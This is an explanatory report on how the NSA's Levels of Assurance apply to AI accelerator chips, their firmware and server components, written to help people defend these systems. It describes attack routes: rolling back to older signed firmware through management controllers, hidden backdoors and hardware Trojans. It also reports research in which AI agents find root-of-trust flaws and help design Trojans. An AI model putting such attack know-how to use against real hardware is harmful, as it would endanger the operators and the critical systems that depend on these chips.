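# Hardware assurance levels for AI accelerator chips and the trustworthiness of their firmware

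## AI accelerators, their firmware and what assurance means

Hardware assurance is confidence, supported by evidence, that a chip has no unexpected features or behavior that an adversary could use. This is hard to establish because a large modern chip has billions of transistors, and ordinary testing confirms that it does what its specification describes without ruling out that it also does something else. Nobody can examine every chip to the same depth, so governments grade the assurance a chip needs by the harm that would follow if it stopped working or an adversary subverted it. *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), sets out the main public scheme, which has three Levels of Assurance for programmable and custom chips.

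AI accelerators are chips built to run the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are NVIDIA's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). How far a government can rely on an accelerator depends as much on its firmware as on its silicon. Firmware is software, stored in a device or loaded onto it, that starts the device and runs its internal controllers below the operating system.

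### From the compute die to the server

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU is a good example of a current accelerator. It is built around two compute dies, which are single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Each is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and a fast link joins them into one GPU. NVIDIA says the two dies together hold 336 billion transistors and 896 Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. Matrix multiplication is most of the work in running an AI model.

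Stacks of memory, each twelve layers high, sit right next to the compute dies to keep those circuits supplied with data. They hold up to 288 gigabytes and deliver up to 22 terabytes a second. The dies and stacks share one package, the sealed unit that goes onto a circuit board. Separate connections link the package to other GPUs, to the server's main processor (CPU) and to the general-purpose PCIe bus. NVIDIA designed the GPU together with five other chips, including a CPU and a switch that carries traffic between GPUs.

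The DGX B300 is the best-documented example of the board and server around an accelerator. It is an NVIDIA server from the Blackwell generation, which preceded Rubin. Its motherboard tray holds the CPUs, and its GPU tray holds the GPUs and the switches that connect them. The motherboard tray also carries a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection that lets an administrator manage the server remotely. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* explains that the administrator can also use this controller to install new firmware without going through the operating system. This is convenient in a hall of several thousand servers, but it also gives whoever controls the management controller a route to most of the other firmware in the machine. The main protection is each part's own check that the maker signed the update.

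### Who writes the firmware

A GPU contains several small processors besides the ones that do the arithmetic, and their code comes from different places, some of it permanently built into the chip. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a security processor in NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that starts as soon as the GPU has power, before the server's driver software loads, and runs code from read-only memory. It checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and starts it, and that piece does the same for the one after. The security processor is the GPU's root of trust, meaning the part of a device (usually code and keys fixed in silicon) on which all its later security checks depend. Nothing checks the root of trust while the chip is starting, so a mistake or a malicious change there undermines everything that follows.

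Other code sits in rewritable memory on the board. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes a program stored there in the older Ampere GPUs, which verifies firmware after each reset and then loads it onto other microcontrollers. Still other code comes in the driver package. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* describes a processor inside the GPU that uses these firmware files to take over setup and management tasks the driver once performed on the CPU. An operator who installs a new driver may therefore also change the code that runs inside the GPU, perhaps without thinking of it as a firmware update.

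NVIDIA writes the GPU's firmware, but many other components in a server have their own. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 components with their own firmware version, six of them on the GPU tray. The list includes a PCIe switch from Broadcom, a network card from Intel, power supplies from Delta and a storage drive from Micron. NVIDIA does not state who wrote each component's firmware, though it normally comes from the component's manufacturer.

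When another company builds the server around NVIDIA's boards, that server's management controller may also handle the GPU's firmware. A support note for Dell's *PowerEdge* servers describes a failed firmware update to an NVIDIA H100 board, delivered through Dell's management controller. The update fails because the controller does not list the board while the server is off. Lenovo's *compute tray firmware* instructions also have the administrator check firmware versions through the management controller. In such machines, the GPU may be exactly as NVIDIA shipped it while the controller that reports its firmware version runs another company's code.

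### Fixed and programmable chips

Most AI accelerators are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips whose logic is fixed during manufacture. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is manufactured as a large grid of uncommitted logic, which the user configures into a specific circuit by loading a file. The NSA also counts some smaller, similar devices as FPGAs, including the complex programmable logic devices (CPLDs) that often handle routine control tasks on a circuit board.

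Whether a chip is an ASIC or an FPGA affects who can tamper with it, and when. The factory that makes an ASIC receives the complete design and can work out what each part is for. A factory that makes FPGAs usually cannot know what circuit a customer will load, which makes targeted tampering harder. But anyone who can replace the configuration file can change the FPGA's circuit years after the sale.

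NSA published detailed guidance for FPGAs before ASICs. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* page dates its recommended practices for FPGAs at the two higher levels to February and June 2023. The first reports on ASICs came out on August 25, 2026. One is a catalog of threats in 18 categories, and the other is a set of practices for the lowest level. IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* describes the set of practices as the first of three planned reports.

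The FPGA guidance is still relevant to accelerators. The three levels and the criteria behind them are the same for both kinds of chip. Accelerator servers also contain programmable chips, and the B300's firmware list has one FPGA, on the GPU tray, and four CPLDs. More importantly, an accelerator shares the FPGA's main weakness. Its circuits are fixed, but much of its behavior depends on files loaded after the sale. The FPGA guidance has a document devoted to authenticating such files. The ASIC guidance does not cover firmware running on the chip, according to Rambus, a company that sells security technology for chips.

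### Failure and subversion

When NSA grades a system, it considers both failure, in which the system stops working, and subversion, in which an adversary makes it act for them. It considers both because failure takes a capability away from the owner, while subversion may let the adversary use that capability against the owner.

NVIDIA's change notes for the B300's management controller record that servers had been shutting down unexpectedly because of incorrect CPU temperature thresholds. The error was unintentional, and a firmware update fixed it. But an outsider who could change those thresholds could shut down a data center at a time of their choosing.

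Reliability therefore does not guarantee security. Reliability engineers can assume that faults are not deliberate, so they measure a failure rate on a sample and install spares. A spare does not help if it comes from the same design and carries the same malicious change, and a sample will pass every test if the change stays dormant until it receives a signal. NSA calls the degree to which an attack takes effect only in circumstances the adversary chooses its "targetability", and notes that standard testing is more likely to find poorly targetable attacks.

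NSA's definition of hardware assurance covers degraded reliability if an adversary caused it. It also covers known vulnerabilities that an adversary could use, whether or not anyone planted them, so an accidental programming mistake can lower a chip's assurance just as sabotage can. The B300 release of August 2026 included security fixes for potential vulnerabilities in the GPU tray.

Simple parts can also be dangerous. NSA gives the example of a component that distributes power through a system. It may be simple and handle nothing sensitive, but its subversion could be catastrophic. The B300's power supplies, which run their own firmware, fit that description fairly well.

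A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. For example, an engineer at a design contractor might add a few dozen logic gates that do nothing until a particular long number passes through the memory controller, then remove the barrier between two customers' data. Every chip made from that design would contain the added gates. A backdoor is a hidden or undeclared means of access or control built into a device, and it doesn't require a malicious circuit. A factory debugging port is a backdoor if the maker leaves it working in the chips it sells without telling the buyers. NSA lists internal debugging features that can change a device's configuration as part of the publicly available technology an attacker can use.

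The security processor in NVIDIA's recent GPUs has an interface that lets software change certain settings, such as memory error correction, without new firmware. The Linux kernel documentation describes this interface, which makes it a management feature. An undocumented setting on the same interface that let an outsider take control would be a backdoor, and a buyer could not easily tell from the outside whether one existed.

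### Trust and assurance

US defense policy has two ways of gaining confidence in a chip. The older one is based on the supplier, and the other on evidence about the chip and how it was designed and made. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), an office of the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), accredits companies that design, manufacture, package or test chips. In DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, "trusted" refers to "the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) defines evidence-based assurance as justified confidence that rests on a logical evaluation of evidence supported by data. Test results, the chip's security features, the way the maker handled design blocks bought from other companies, and the use of an accredited supplier all count as evidence, so trust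 can support assurance.

An accredited factory will still manufacture a design that somebody corrupted before it arrived, and evidence covers only what someone thought to test. The expense of dedicated facilities has also weakened the case for relying on accredited suppliers. Slides in the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* reproduce a congressional committee's view that measurable assurance, which is closer to commercial quality control, would be more viable in the long run.

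Buyers of accelerators may hardly be able to rely on supplier accreditation at all. The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) requires custom chips for critical defense systems to come from an accredited supplier, unless none is available and the head of the purchasing organization approves another source. DMEA calls these custom military chips "ASICs", a term that engineers also apply to commercial GPUs. But makers design commercial GPUs for cloud companies and sell the same part to everyone, so the rule for custom chips does not naturally apply to them, and confidence in them has to come mostly from evidence.

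### Three positions a government can be in

What a government needs to know about an accelerator depends on who has the chip in hand and whom the government suspects.

A government may run accelerators in its own critical systems. The Department of Defense's rules for critical systems apply to national security systems, to any other defense system where a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have a high impact, and to systems that support functions such as nuclear command and missile defense. The government owns these machines and can guard them, cut them off from outside networks and take samples apart in a laboratory. An adversary must get in through the supply chain, the network or an insider. The government needs the chip to match an uncorrupted design and the firmware to be what the maker released, free of flaws an attacker could use. Both must remain true after every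 update. The chip must also keep working, because the military could lose a capability if it simply failed.

A government may instead rely on exported chips to report on their use. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, the draft allows for facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chip itself. If the signal comes from the chip, the person with the most reason to falsify it may be the chip's owner, who can work on the chip for as long as they like with whatever tools they choose. The chip must therefore hold a secret key that its owner cannot extract, and run reporting firmware that its owner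 cannot replace. Attestation, in which a device signs a report of its identity and loaded firmware for someone elsewhere to check, has the same requirements. Even when these are met, a missing report does not show whether a chip has been smuggled, broken or merely unplugged.

In the remaining case, a government buys chips from a maker under a rival's jurisdiction, as Chinese public bodies do with NVIDIA. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) summarizes a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents. The review found Chinese computing projects worth over $3 billion with ties to restricted NVIDIA processors. The buyers included universities, state-owned engineering groups and ventures backed by local governments. The total includes plans as well as finished installations, so it overstates what is running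 today.

These buyers have the chips in their own buildings, which helps against thieves and saboteurs but much less against the maker. They need to know that the maker did not build in a backdoor and will not add one in a later update, whether by choice or on its government's orders. A valid signature on the firmware cannot establish either, because it shows only that the firmware came from the maker. If the chips came through resellers, as restricted chips often do, the buyers also have to worry that a reseller tampered with them.

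American legislators would like GPUs to have a location signal that the owner cannot turn off, which is close to what Chinese buyers have reason to fear. If NVIDIA published exactly how the signal worked, it would no longer be a backdoor in the strict sense, but a buyer in China would still need a way to confirm, without relying on NVIDIA, that the chip sent nothing else.

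## How the US levels are assigned

NSA's definitions of the three levels date from July 2022. Under them, a program (the government office that buys a system and the contractors who build it) first grades the whole system by the harm that could come from it, then grades each custom or programmable chip inside. The same model of FPGA can therefore be LoA1 in a warehouse system and LoA3 in a missile-warning network. The chip's level determines which attackers the program has to plan for and which protections it has to apply.

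### The system's level

LoA1 is for systems whose failure would noticeably reduce a government capability, and whose subversion could harm US personnel, property or interests. The level applies only if the Department of Defense would still have its essential operational capabilities while the system is down.

At LoA2, failure would have grave consequences and subversion could do serious harm. Essential capabilities may suffer, but the department can bring backups online under a continuity plan, and the failure would not cascade across many US or allied military systems.

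At LoA3, failure would have extremely grave consequences and subversion could do exceptionally grave harm. Either one may threaten the survival of the US government, may spread across many defense systems fast enough to immediately damage overall readiness, and will interrupt essential capabilities. The guidance does not apply to systems below LoA1, but NSA suggests that their programs consider LoA1 protections.

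The wording of the levels resembles that of the US classification system for government secrets. Information is Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. Officials have decades of practice applying these terms, but the terms have no numerical thresholds.

The criteria also leave a gap. Suppose the loss of a satellite ground station would be grave and the department has no backup for it, but the loss would not spread to other systems or threaten the government's survival. The station does not fit LoA2, which assumes a backup, or LoA3. NSA's shorter version of the criteria closes the gap by putting every system with dramatic but not existential consequences at LoA2. NSA also calls the longer criteria "typical", which leaves the person who assigns the level some discretion.

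The Milestone Decision Authority, the official who approves a defense program's move from one stage to the next, has the final word on the system's level. The program then works out the level of each component. If it is unsure about a component, it can ask the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), the group of US defense laboratories behind the levels, before its preliminary design review.

### From the system to its components

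The program rates each component by how its failure would affect the system's mission. The department uses four levels of criticality. Level 1 means total mission failure, Level 2 means significant or unacceptable degradation, Level 3 means partial or acceptable degradation, and Level 4 means a negligible effect. The numbering is confusing because Level 1 is the most serious level of criticality, while LoA1 is the least demanding level of assurance.

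The system's level and the component's criticality together give the component's level. Johnson (2023), in *Field Programmable Gate Array Levels of Assurance and Best Practices Overview*, a set of slides from JFAC, gives the complete table:

| System's level | Negligible | Partial or acceptable | Significant or unacceptable | Total mission failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoA1 | Not applicable | LoA1 | LoA1 | LoA1 |
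| LoA2 | LoA1 | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA2 |
| LoA3 | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA3 | LoA3 |

No component can have a higher level than its system, a rule Johnson also states. In an LoA2 or LoA3 system, a component is assigned one level below the system if its failure would cause only partial degradation. In an LoA3 system, every custom chip needs at least LoA1, even if its importance is negligible.

NSA illustrates the procedure with an airplane. The Milestone Decision Authority and the program decide that the airplane as a whole needs LoA3. The program lists the critical components and provisionally assigns LoA3 to each. It then analyzes them one by one, lowers a component's level only if the analysis shows it to be less critical, and applies the protections for each component's final level.

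A commenter on security technologist Bruce Schneier's 2022 blog post *Levels of Assurance for DoD Microelectronics* was surprised that the airplane's ground speed sensor ends up at LoA1, its flight controls at LoA2 and its encrypted communications at LoA3. According to the table, losing an LoA2 component in an LoA3 system causes only partial, acceptable degradation. Pilots would not normally consider the loss of flight controls acceptable, but the grades make sense if the airplane has backup flight controls and no substitute for its encrypted radio. The speed sensor must also be unable to influence the flight controls directly, or it would need a higher level.

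### The connection rule

NSA says a networked component should not have a lower assurance level than any component with which it has a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection. A trusted relationship exists whenever one device provides input that another has the privileges to act on. Devices that share a bus or a network are a risk to each other even if nobody intends them to communicate.

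Without this rule, a program could spend heavily on protecting a component and gain little. For example, if a flight computer at LoA3 acts on readings from a sensor at LoA1, the program has defended the computer against an attack by a country but the sensor only against a small team. An attacker would subvert the sensor and feed the computer false readings. The computer's protections would not help, because the computer would be working as designed.

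The rule also corrects a weakness in the criticality grades, which measure only what happens when a component fails. A component whose failure would matter little can still be dangerous if an adversary controls it. NSA therefore lets a program lower a part's level only if the program shows that the part is less important and that an adversary who compromised it could not reach or influence anything more critical.

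A program can keep a lower level for the sensor if it puts a filter between the sensor and the flight computer. For instance, the flight computer might compare the sensor's reading with those of two instruments of a different design and discard it if it doesn't match. NSA does not define how good a filter has to be. The component that does the filtering presumably needs the higher level, because the flight computer depends on it.

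Connections also form chains. If a sensor has an unfiltered connection to a data recorder and the recorder has one to the flight computer, the recorder must match the computer's level and the sensor must match the recorder's. A program can map its components, drawing a line for each trusted relationship or unfiltered connection. Every component in a connected group then gets the highest level that the table gives to any of them.

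### An AI cluster for military planning

The following example is invented and does not come from NSA. A military headquarters has a cluster of several hundred AI accelerators, which its planners use to compare supply routes, estimate fuel needs and draft orders. If the cluster went down, the planners would go back to their older software, and planning would take days instead of hours. The Milestone Decision Authority decides that an outage would degrade an essential capability, that the older software is an adequate backup, and that other military systems would keep running. Given these judgments and the serious harm someone could do by secretly altering the plans, the cluster is LoA2.

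The program should assess the effect of all the accelerators failing together. They have the same design and run the same firmware, so one flaw could stop them all at once. That would cause total mission failure, which gives LoA2. The effect could look negligible if the program considered only one accelerator failing, because the cluster's software would move its work to another.

The network card in this example carries the planners' requests into the cluster. The headquarters also has a slower connection that uses another maker's card. If every card of the main type failed, the planners would wait longer for their results but would still get them. That is partial degradation, so the card is assigned LoA1 under the table.

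The management controller looks even less important. If it stopped responding, the accelerators would keep running, but administrators would have to manage the machines in person. The program might reasonably rate this effect as negligible, which again gives LoA1.

The connection rule changes two of these three grades by requiring the management controller and the network card to have the accelerator's level. The management controller can install firmware on other parts, so it provides input that those parts act on, and the accelerator's signature check offers only weak protection. A subverted controller might install an older version that the maker signed before discovering a flaw in it. It could also misreport which version is running or turn off the server. The network card shares a bus with the accelerator, and the cards in AI servers can often read and write the accelerator's memory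 directly because that is faster.

| Component | If the whole type fails | LoA2 cluster: table alone | LoA2 cluster: with connections | LoA3 cluster: table alone | LoA3 cluster: with connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Total mission failure | LoA2 | LoA2 | LoA3 | LoA3 |
| Network card | Partial degradation | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA2 | LoA3 |
| Management controller | Negligible effect | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA1 | LoA3 |

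If the headquarters relied on the cluster so heavily that it became an LoA3 system, the management controller would move from the lowest level to the highest. The same reasoning would probably raise the power supplies, the storage drives and the switches. The parts of an AI server trust each other for speed and convenience, so most of them will end up at the same level. The program should put the management controllers on an isolated network, which would make them harder to reach from outside but would not separate a controller from the accelerator next to it.

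Connections to other systems are harder to grade. Suppose the LoA2 cluster receives data from an LoA3 intelligence system and sends requests back. The connection rule would require LoA3 for the network card unless something filters the traffic, but the ceiling that Johnson describes allows nothing in the cluster to be higher than LoA2. Only a good filter between the two systems seems to satisfy both.

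### The attacker each level must withstand

A component's level determines how capable an attacker the program has to plan for. NSA describes attacks by five criteria. Three of them, access, technology and investment, make up the cost of an attack. The other two, the value of the attack's effect and its targetability, make up its utility, or usefulness.

| Criterion | LoA1 | Added at LoA2 | Added at LoA3 |
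|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One available point | One difficult point, or several available ones | Several difficult points |
| Technology | Public technology | Technology that is not yet public but would probably work | Technology that an adversary could feasibly develop |
| Investment | About six person-years or less | At most 50 work-years | A national priority |
| Value of effect | Disables or subverts a system | Creates a vulnerability for later use | Degrades performance |
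| Targetability | The attacker controls target and timing | Works on only some systems, which the attacker cannot choose | Blind, with little control over the outcome |

NSA counts any network with an internet connection as an available point of access, whatever other security it has. It also counts a single American without a security clearance and a foreign-owned company that services part of the supply chain. By this definition, the factory that makes NVIDIA's data-center GPUs is an available point, because it belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company. Difficult points include one network with no outside connection, one American with a clearance, and the shipping methods that the government approves for Secret and Top Secret material. At LoA3, the attacker may have several people in different parts of the design team or the factory.

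Public technology includes hacking tools, commercial chip-design software, laboratory equipment used as its maker intended, open-source projects, published academic research and the results of unclassified government research. At LoA2 the attacker may also use techniques that researchers have shown to be practical but nobody sells as a tool. At LoA3 the technology need not exist yet, and there need not be any sign that an adversary is working on it.

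NSA puts the investment needed for an LoA1 attack at about six person-years or less of work by people who know the type of chip and its field of use and who work only on this target. An LoA2 attack takes at most 50 person-years and can draw on a wider range of specialists, such as physicists and materials scientists. NSA gives no figure for LoA3, where a country makes the attack a priority and coordinates many organizations to carry it out.

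An attack that slows a communications link degrades it, but if the link becomes too slow to carry any meaningful message, NSA treats it as disabled. An attack that shuts a chip down belongs at LoA1 only if the attacker can still control when this happens once the chip is in service. The trigger can be very simple, such as a change in the chip's surroundings that happens only in certain operations. If the attacker must set the date of failure in advance and cannot change it later, the attack is blind.

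An attack counts as LoA1 only if it meets all five LoA1 criteria. If it goes beyond any of them, it belongs to a higher level. NSA also uses a rougher method that grades an attack's cost and usefulness as high, moderate or low. Attacks with low cost and high usefulness are LoA1. Other attacks with low or moderate cost and high or moderate usefulness are LoA2. Attacks with high cost or low usefulness are LoA3.

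LoA3 systems, the most important, must withstand the least useful attacks as well as the cheap and effective ones, because each level includes everything below it. NSA uses cost and usefulness together to measure how likely an attack is. Adversaries will mostly choose attacks that are cheap and do what they want, so every system in the scheme needs protection from those. An expensive attack with an uncertain result is unlikely, and for most systems protecting against it would waste money. It may be worth the money for a system whose loss could bring down the government, because an attack that is a thousand times less likely produces the same expected loss if it does a thousand times more harm.

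This reasoning is less reliable for the most expensive attacks. Some are nearly useless, and defending against all of those would make no sense. NSA therefore tells LoA3 programs to analyze their own system and drop the attacks that do not matter to it. It adds that the most worrying blind attacks are usually not the most expensive ones, which is a good reason not to drop blind attacks on cost alone.

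### Impact is a judgment

The definitions don't settle which level the planning cluster should get, so two careful officials could grade it differently. One might assign LoA1 because the older software replaces the cluster in real time, while the other might assign LoA2 because a delay of several days is grave in a war.

Backups complicate the choice of level because they help with failure but hardly at all with subversion. The planners can switch to the older software if the cluster stops, but they won't know to switch if an adversary makes it slightly underestimate the fuel needed on one route. The full criteria cover both cases, but NSA's shorter version mentions only failure. A program that used only the shorter version could easily give an AI system too low a level, since AI systems are often convenient rather than indispensable, yet people act on their output.

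The appropriate level can also change over time, even if the cluster does not. After several years of planning with the cluster, the staff may no longer be able to work well with the older software, which would then no longer be the working backup that justified LoA2.

The people involved also have an incentive to choose a low level. Johnson explains that only the program carries out the protections, and that their cost was not a primary consideration when JFAC wrote the guidance. The same program analyzes how critical the components are. The Milestone Decision Authority can correct a system level that is too low, but this official also wants the program to finish on time.

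### One chip in systems of every level

The levels apply to systems, but the makers of AI accelerators do not sell a separate model for each level. The same GPU model may run a chatbot for a personnel office and also analyze satellite images for nuclear command. An adversary who subverted its design would affect both systems.

Suppose an attack on a chip takes 40 work-years. The personnel office's system is LoA1, so its program does not have to consider an attack of that size. That is sensible for the office alone, because nobody would spend 40 work-years on a personnel office. But if the chip is in 50 government systems, the attack takes less than one work-year per system. An adversary might also spend all 40 work-years to reach the one LoA3 system and get into the other 49 with no extra work.

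The criteria consider cascades, in which one system's failure brings down others, but systems that fail together because they contain the same chip are a different problem. An official who grades each of the 50 systems alone might assign it LoA1, although losing all of them in one day would be far worse than anything LoA1 describes.

JFAC seems to be aware of this. NSA says in its guide to FPGAs at LoA1 that programs at this level do not have to defend against an adversary who modifies a whole family of FPGAs at the design stage. But JFAC asks even these programs to report which FPGAs they use, which could at least make it possible to see how many systems depend on the same chip. There is a strong case for collecting the same information about accelerators, because there are only a few important models and many buyers.

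### When AI does the expert work

The labor thresholds assume that expert work is scarce and slow. Other schemes make similar assumptions. For example, the Common Criteria, the international rules for certifying product security, also measure the effort an attack takes. Six person-years is roughly 12,000 hours of skilled work, which used to be a serious obstacle for anyone without the backing of a government or large company. In 2026, AI systems began to do some of this work in days.

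Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that one of the company's AI models found on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model took about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing fees to find, develop and check the attack. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The researcher who supervised the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

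HAWK was not in use anywhere, and mathematical work does not require access to a chip factory. Still, under NSA's definition the six person-years must come from people who already have the relevant expertise, and in the HAWK case a non-specialist got an expert result.

Checking results can take much longer than finding them. The same model also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. It found the attack in a week, and Anthropic then had two researchers spend nearly a month checking it. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it. An attacker who has bought an accelerator can likewise check a firmware attack quickly by trying it, while someone who plants a change in a factory has to wait for the chips before testing it.

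For part of 2026, it was unclear whether any of this would carry over to hardware. *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, by Arteris, a company that sells technology for connecting the parts of a chip, pointed out that the leading models had found flaws in every major operating system and browser, but that none of the disclosed flaws were in GPUs, startup firmware or silicon. It described this as the limit of what AI could do so far.

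That boundary has since moved. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) built a set of cooperating AI agents that search for security flaws in roots of trust. They tested the agents on three open-source projects. One of them, Caliptra, is a root of trust for data-center chips, so it is about as close to an AI accelerator as public research can get. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown security flaws. The agents searched both firmware and the design code from which engineers produce the circuits.

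An older flaw in Caliptra shows why such work used to need specialists. Its firmware accepted certain commands without checking the sender's privileges, so an unprivileged sender could disable the device or read and write memory directly. A tool that looks for crashes would have missed the flaw because it didn't cause any. To recognize it, a person or an agent has to know what each part of the device is supposed to trust. For each project, MacDonald and colleagues give their agents a description of these trust relationships, at most 90 lines long.

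The agents still miss many flaws. Of 34 known flaws in Caliptra, they found 10 using Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 using Gemini 4 Argon, both Google models. With Flash, the searching agents found 18 of the known flaws, but the reviewing agents wrongly dismissed 8 of them. In five repeated runs, 16 of 25 issues turned up only once. A defender therefore has to keep scanning without knowing when to stop, while an attacker may need only one flaw that the defender's scans missed. The count of 64 also includes missing safeguards that would matter only in combination with another attack, and MacDonald and colleagues did not attack any real chips.

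Their agents could also read the source code. An outsider usually cannot do this with a commercial accelerator's firmware and has to reconstruct what the program does from its compiled form. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) finds that AI agents looking for flaws in operating systems, drivers and firmware do better when they have good reverse-engineering tools, and when they follow a structured series of steps rather than simply being asked to find a flaw. The work therefore still takes some skill, but setting up such a system once takes much less effort than employing a team for years.

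Keeping the best models secret will not keep this ability from adversaries for long. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review with several authors from the US standards agency NIST, finds that by October 2025 AI agents could discover, confirm and repair flaws in real software without human help. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, caught up on discovery and confirmation within months. A foreign intelligence service can therefore use them without an American company giving permission or seeing what it does.

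Easier discovery of vulnerabilities has not yet led to visibly faster attacks. Lbath and colleagues compared a decade of public records and found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, while the time from disclosure to attack hardly changed. False alarms also take up people's time. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks found in the spring that about 30 percent of the flaws AI models reported in its products were not real. However, the attackers in NSA's scheme are governments, and public records are a poor guide to what governments do in secret.

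*CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models can also automate much of the expert work of designing research examples of hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit. An attacker would still need a way to get the change into somebody else's chip.

AI affects some attacks much more than others because the most demanding criterion decides an attack's level. Reducing labor moves an attack to a lower level only if labor was what kept it at the higher one. For example, a hypothetical attack on an accelerator's firmware might need 20 work-years, 16 for analyzing code and 4 for laboratory work, and meet the LoA1 criteria in every other way. It would belong to LoA2. If AI cut the analysis work by a factor of ten, the total would fall to 5.6 work-years and the attack would belong to LoA1. If the 20 work-years were instead split evenly between analysis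 and laboratory work, the attack would stay at LoA2 even if AI eliminated the analysis. An attack that needs two insiders in different parts of a factory stays at LoA3 no matter how capable the attacker's software is.

Firmware attacks are therefore the most likely to move to a lower level, since they consist largely of reading and testing code and don't require access to the factory. A program with an LoA1 accelerator may now face attacks that LoA2 programs had to address in 2022 but LoA1 programs did not.

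The definition does not make clear how a program should count work done by an AI system. NSA sets the LoA1 limit at the equivalent of about six person-years. If a program counts the time human experts would have taken, an attack in which an AI system does 20 person-years of work over a weekend is at LoA2, and an LoA1 program can ignore it. But the limit is meant to estimate the resources an attack takes, because attacks that take fewer resources are more likely. For that purpose the program should count the money, time and people the attacker needs, which is also how NSA describes investment in general. *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) confirms that the ASIC reports of August 2026 still grade attacks by the resources they require, so the question is as relevant to new accelerators as it is to FPGAs.

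Defenders can use the same tools, and they see the source code before anyone else. MacDonald and colleagues report that their agents checked more than 800 proposed code changes in three root-of-trust projects in four months. This works best before manufacture, because a maker can update flawed firmware later, but flaws in the circuits or the permanent startup code remain in every chip already sold. An accelerator designed in 2023 may still be running in 2030, and its permanent code will have to withstand whatever models attackers have by then.

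## What the levels require and where AI accelerators fall outside them

Once a program knows a chip's level, it looks up NSA's guide for that kind of chip at that level, which lists threats and the protections against each one. So far, only FPGAs have a guide for all three levels. NSA considers an FPGA to have reached its level when the program has applied every protection, picking one option where the guide offers several. The guides cover the chip's manufacture, purchase, programming and first attachment to a circuit board. After that, the program has to work out its own protections.

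### Ten threats to an FPGA

| Threat | What the adversary does | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaw | Uses a weakness in the FPGA or in its design software | All |
| Malicious counterfeit | Slips a fake or altered chip into the supply | All |
| Compromised design work | Changes the program's circuit design, its tests or its files | All |
| Compromised assembly or provisioning | Swaps chips, keys or configuration data while a contractor builds the boards | All |
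| Compromised third-party design | Hides a malicious function in a ready-made circuit design that the program buys | All |
| Swapped configuration file | Replaces the file that sets the FPGA's circuit | All |
| Substituted design software | Gives the program a modified copy of the FPGA maker's design tools | All |
| FPGA family altered at design | Changes the FPGA itself while its maker is designing it | LoA2 and LoA3 |
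| Compromised ready-made board | Tampers with a commercial computer board that contains an FPGA | All |
| Design software altered at its source | Corrupts the design tools while their maker is developing them | LoA2 and LoA3 |

The two threats that NSA leaves out at LoA1 both involve an adversary who has infiltrated the FPGA maker's development work. The other eight appear at every level, but some cover more at higher levels. At LoA2, for example, a known flaw is one that somebody has published, while LoA3 adds flaws that the adversary found and kept secret and flaws that the maker knows about but has not disclosed. Public databases don't list these undisclosed flaws, so NSA tells programs to also ask the maker's engineers about unreleased reports.

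### Counterfeit chips

At LoA1, a counterfeit is a chip from an unauthorized factory that behaves like the real one. The program can catch it with a cryptographic identity check if the genuine FPGA contains a private key that no command can read out. The program sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the program checks the signature with a public key. The program must get that public key from the maker, because a dishonest distributor could supply a false one. A counterfeit fails the check because it doesn't have the private key.

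The identity check is no longer enough at LoA2, where the adversary may have compromised the authorized factory or added something inside the package of a genuine chip. NSA's examples include a second die that monitors the first and a kill switch. The genuine die still has its key and signs correctly, so a chip with such an addition passes the check. The program must therefore also physically inspect a random sample of chips, for instance with X-rays.

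LoA3 also covers chips that the authorized factory makes from stolen layout files under a different product name, and chips whose speed or reliability an adversary has reduced. The program must strip down at least one chip layer by layer and compare images of each layer with the maker's layout files or with a chip bought directly from the maker. If the chip's features are too small for current laboratory methods, NSA advises contacting JFAC.

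A buyer of AI accelerators could follow much of this. The identity check works for any chip that holds such a key, and X-rays work for any package, though images of a crowded one take longer to interpret. Comparing layers would be much harder, because data-center GPUs have some of the smallest features in production and the buyer would need either NVIDIA's layout files or a reference chip it has good reason to trust.

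### Altered design software

FPGA designers describe a circuit in code, and the FPGA maker's software turns that code into a configuration file. An adversary who controls the software can add a backdoor that doesn't appear in the designers' code.

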